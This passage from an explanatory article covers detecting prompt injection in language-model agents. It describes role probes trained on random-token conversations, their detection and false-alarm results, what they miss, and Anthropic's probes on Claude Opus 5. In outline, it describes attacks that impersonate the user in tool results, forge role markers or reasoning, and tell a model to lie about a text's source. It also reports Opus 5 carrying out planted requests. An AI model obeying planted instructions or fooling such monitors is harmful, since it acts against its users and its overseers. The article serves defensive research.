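Anthropic introduced the history check to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning, and gives privacy as a reason for the account rule. The history check should also make planted instructions harder to hide. An attacker could still get a model to reason about a malicious instruction, but would have to leave it in the visible conversation, because deleting it would change the history. The account rule would stop the attack more directly, because the server would drop the attacker's reasoning block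 when the victim resumed the session from an unlinked account.

### Comparing the model's reading with the true source

Reasoning signatures don't protect against a web page that impersonates the user. The server can identify the page as tool text, but it also needs to detect whether the model has mistaken part of it for something else.

The simplest check is to ask the model. Edelman and colleagues found that this raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean conversations on either Gemma 4 31B or Qwen3.5-27B, but a single line in an injection telling the model how to answer defeated the check in most cases. The extra questions would also require a lot of computing power.

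An injection can tell a model what to say, but it can't directly dictate the model's activations. Edelman and colleagues therefore turned to role probes, which Ye and colleagues had first built by putting the same passage inside different role markers. They kept the linear classifier but trained it on whole conversations made of random tokens:

1. They generated conversations with system, user, assistant and tool turns in a partly random order, and separated the turns with the model's genuine special tokens.
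2. They filled the turns with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The typical turn had about 40 tokens, and even the tools' names and inputs were random.
3. They ran the model on each conversation and recorded its activations, from every layer, for eight tokens in tool results and eight in user or assistant messages.
4. They trained the probe to tell the tool tokens from the others.

The researchers trained each probe on 86,650 of these conversations. The text is gibberish, so the role shows only in the markers and the arrangement of the turns, not in style or subject. The probe therefore has to learn how the model's activations differ when the model is reading a tool result. To the researchers' surprise, random text worked better than anything else they tried.

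When the model later reads a real web page, the probe scores every token on whether the model seems to be treating it as something other than tool text. The page gets the score of its highest-scoring token, because averaging would let an attacker hide a short injection in a long stretch of harmless text. The server raises an alarm when the page's score passes a set threshold. The probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation.

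### Detection with few false alarms

Agents read far more harmless text than malicious text, so a detector is useful only if it rarely raises a false alarm. Edelman and colleagues compared detectors at false-positive rates below 1%.

The role probes detected more than 99% of the injections on both Gemma and Qwen and flagged none of the clean examples. The injections came from AgentDojo and the researchers' own tool-use tests, and ranged from plain imitations of a user's writing to complete forgeries with fake markers. The researchers kept only injections that had succeeded against the model at least once in eight attempts. This left about 6,700 for Qwen and about 3,900 for Gemma, on which injections without fake markers often failed.

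With 2,156 clean examples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 700. Most of these examples came from the researchers' own simple tests, and only 512 came from a separate collection of agent conversations. Real web pages include chat logs, interviews and guides to using AI models, which may look more like user messages than the clean examples do.

The role probes also did better than three other kinds of probe:

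- **Probes built in the style of Ye and colleagues:** these did much worse, even though the researchers favoured them by choosing the best version on the test results.
- **Probes trained on a mixture of injections:** these learned to separate clean tool results from injected ones, using attacks similar to those in the test.
- **Probes trained only on injections without fake markers:** these did worse than the probes that had learned from the full mixture.

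The role probes outperformed detectors trained on similar attacks, even though the role probes were not trained on any attacks. This suggests that they detect something successful injections have in common, rather than the wording of particular examples. However, the detectors were trained on only 800 conversations and might have done better with more. The role probes are also more practical to train because they use random conversations, which are much easier to produce than realistic attacks.

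The role probes also detected the injections that told the model to lie about their source, but that instruction targeted a different detector. Edelman and colleagues didn't report a harder test in which an attacker could revise an injection until it fooled the model without triggering the probes.

### What a role probe can't detect

A role probe detects only attacks that change which role the model assigns to the text. The researchers acknowledge that their probes can't detect a prompt injection if the model obeys an order in a web page while correctly treating it as tool text. Other probes test for more general signs of an attack. Edelman and colleagues cite one by Abdelnabi and colleagues that measures changes in activations that suggest the model has drifted from the user's task.

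Forged reasoning in a tool result should in principle trigger a role probe, because the model treats it as something other than tool text. But the probes' training conversations contrasted tool results only with user and assistant messages, and the tests covered impersonations of users, not CoT Forgery. It is therefore unknown whether these probes would catch forged reasoning.

A probe that separates tool text from everything else can't be used unchanged on forged reasoning in a user's message, because it wouldn't be expected to respond when the model mistakes user text for reasoning. The server would need a probe that distinguishes those two roles, like the one Ye and colleagues used to measure CoTness, and could then flag user text that scores high. Such a detector might also flag users who paste in a model's reasoning for ordinary purposes, such as asking to have it explained. Ye and colleagues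 left the use of their probes for detection as an open question.

### Probes on Claude Opus 5

At least one company already uses probes against prompt injection. Edelman and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on the model, as describing linear probes that detect and flag injected instructions. By their account, the probes target instructions that don't belong, a broader category than text whose true role differs from the one the model has assigned it.

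Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, says that the success rate of prompt injection falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's own training, the probes and its coding agent's Auto Mode. That figure covers all three, so it doesn't show how much the probes contribute. The model by itself had already become much more resistant. Anthropic reports that in one test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time on Opus 5 with extended thinking, compared with 31.5% on Opus 4.8.

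Running a probe on every conversation also seems practical. The security company NeuralTrust describes a separate Anthropic system for detecting misuse in hacking. A probe screens the activations of all Opus 5 traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more computing. A provider could handle alarms from a role probe in the same way, so that a false alarm would use some extra computing instead of interrupting the user's task.

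Other results for Opus 5 look equally strong. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But when Edelman and colleagues impersonated the user in tool results, Opus 5 carried out the planted requests as often as the real user's.

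Much of the difference probably comes from what the tests measured. Tests of prompt injection usually count harmful actions, while Edelman and colleagues compared planted requests, some harmless, with the same requests from the real user. They also switched off the formatting that stopped their attack on Opus 5. They don't say whether Anthropic's probes were active during their experiments, so we can't tell from their results whether the probes would have caught the forged users.
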